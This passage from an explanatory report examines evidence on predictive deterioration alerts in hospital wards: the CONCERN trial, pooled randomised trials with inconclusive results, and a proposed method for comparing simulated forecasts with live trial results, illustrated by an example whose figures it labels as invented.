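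The table counts only each patient's first event, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer, not a death. A tool that increased transfers could appear to reduce deaths without saving anyone. The raw counts suggest this isn't the whole explanation. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so even if all 58 extra patients had later died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain. A count of all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer, would settle the question.

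Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, so the analysis assigned each event to the unit where the patient was at the time. By chance, 12 of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the CONCERN units. Deaths are more common in intensive care, so this imbalance would raise the raw death rate under usual care. The researchers adjusted for it, which makes the hazard ratio more trustworthy than the raw rates. Applying that ratio to the usual-care death rate gives one death avoided for about every 300 patients.

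The increase in transfers suggests that staff noticed the icon and acted on it, but the reported outcomes don't include how often they looked at it or what they did next. If another hospital tried CONCERN and saw no benefit, it would have no trial figures on these steps to compare with its own workflow.

### Null results from randomised trials

Across randomised trials, the case for predictive alerts is much weaker. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, combined trials published up to mid-2026. Compared with standard care, surveillance based on predictive models had these results:

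| Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death (odds ratio) | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
| Intensive care transfer (odds ratio) | 0.95 | 0.58 to 1.52 |
| Length of stay (ratio of means) | 0.99 | 0.47 to 2.08 |

These intervals are too wide to show that the alerts don't work. The one for death runs from 39% lower odds to more than double the odds. The estimate for deaths is based on six trials of several technologies, with 13,716 observations in all. It also leaves out CONCERN, because CONCERN reported hazard ratios and Yin and colleagues kept those separate from odds ratios. Leaving out the largest positive trial makes the evidence look less favourable than it is, though including it would have made the estimate depend heavily on a single trial. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all these comparisons of deaths and transfers as very low.

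A pooled estimate can't show why a particular alert failed, because the trials differ in who received the alert and what that person was supposed to do. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, recommend tracing how each output affects the clinician's response, then care, and finally the patient. One of their examples is a language model, rather than a prediction model, that advised clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes, so clinicians had stopped about four in ten. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure. That result alone would not have shown that harmful advice was getting past clinicians.

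### Setting a forecast beside the live result

Published comparisons between simulated forecasts of operational value and later live results are hard to find, and there may be none for a clinical prediction model. None of the live results above was compared with an earlier simulated forecast. This isn't surprising, since few studies of decision-support tools simulate care at all.

*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* estimates the value of automatic ward alerts, and a hospital that installs such a system could check the estimate against its own results. Stanford could make the same check for its artery disease model after rerunning the simulation for the live workflow.

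A hospital could run the check as follows:

1. **Register the forecast.** Before launch, deposit a dated copy of the simulation, the model version, every input and the predicted result with its range. If half the alerts will stay hidden during the trial, simulate that too, because staff will be less busy than after a full launch.
2. **Log each step.** For visible and hidden flags alike, record whether anyone visited the patient, when, what treatment followed and what happened to the patient.
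3. **Fix the live result.** Analyse the trial by the registered method before anyone reruns the simulation.
4. **Replace the wrong inputs.** Put in the observed values one at a time and rerun the simulation after each change.
5. **Compare.** Set the original and corrected forecasts beside the live result, with the uncertainty in each.

Suppose 12 wards like the one in earlier sections randomise 15,000 flagged patients over three months, hiding half of the alerts. The registered forecast was based on the assumptions that there would be 40 true positives per 1,000 patients, 60% of flagged patients would be visited, and visits would prevent a quarter of deteriorations. All the figures below are invented.

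| Version | True positives per 1,000 | Share visited because of the flag | Deteriorations prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered forecast | 40 | 60% | 6.0 |
| With the observed true positives | 38 | 60% | 5.7 |
| With the observed visits to patients with visible flags | 38 | 45% | 4.3 |
| After subtracting visits that would have happened anyway | 38 | 25% | 2.4 |
| Live result (95% interval) | | | 2.0 (0.1 to 3.9) |

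The model found 38 true positives, close to the expected 40. Most of the forecast's error came from the visits. Nurses visited 45% of patients with visible flags, but also 20% of the control group, whose flags were hidden, because some patients already looked ill. The forecast was too high because it included visits that would have happened without the alerts. Without the control group, the hospital would have stopped at an estimate of 4.3 and might have attributed the remaining gap to the nurses' treatment.

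The hospital should not adjust the simulation's assumption that an extra visit prevents 25% of deteriorations to close the remaining gap with the live result. The estimate from the live trial is about 21%, with an interval from 1% to 41%, which is consistent with 25% but does not confirm it.

Visits are much easier to measure than outcomes. A single ward with half its alerts hidden would still show about 200 alerts in a month, enough to estimate a 45% visit rate to within seven percentage points. Evaluators could find within weeks that the assumed 60% rate was wrong, long before they could measure any effect on patients. Forecasting the result for another group of wards before they go live is a stronger test of the corrected simulation, because the simulation has not used any of their data.
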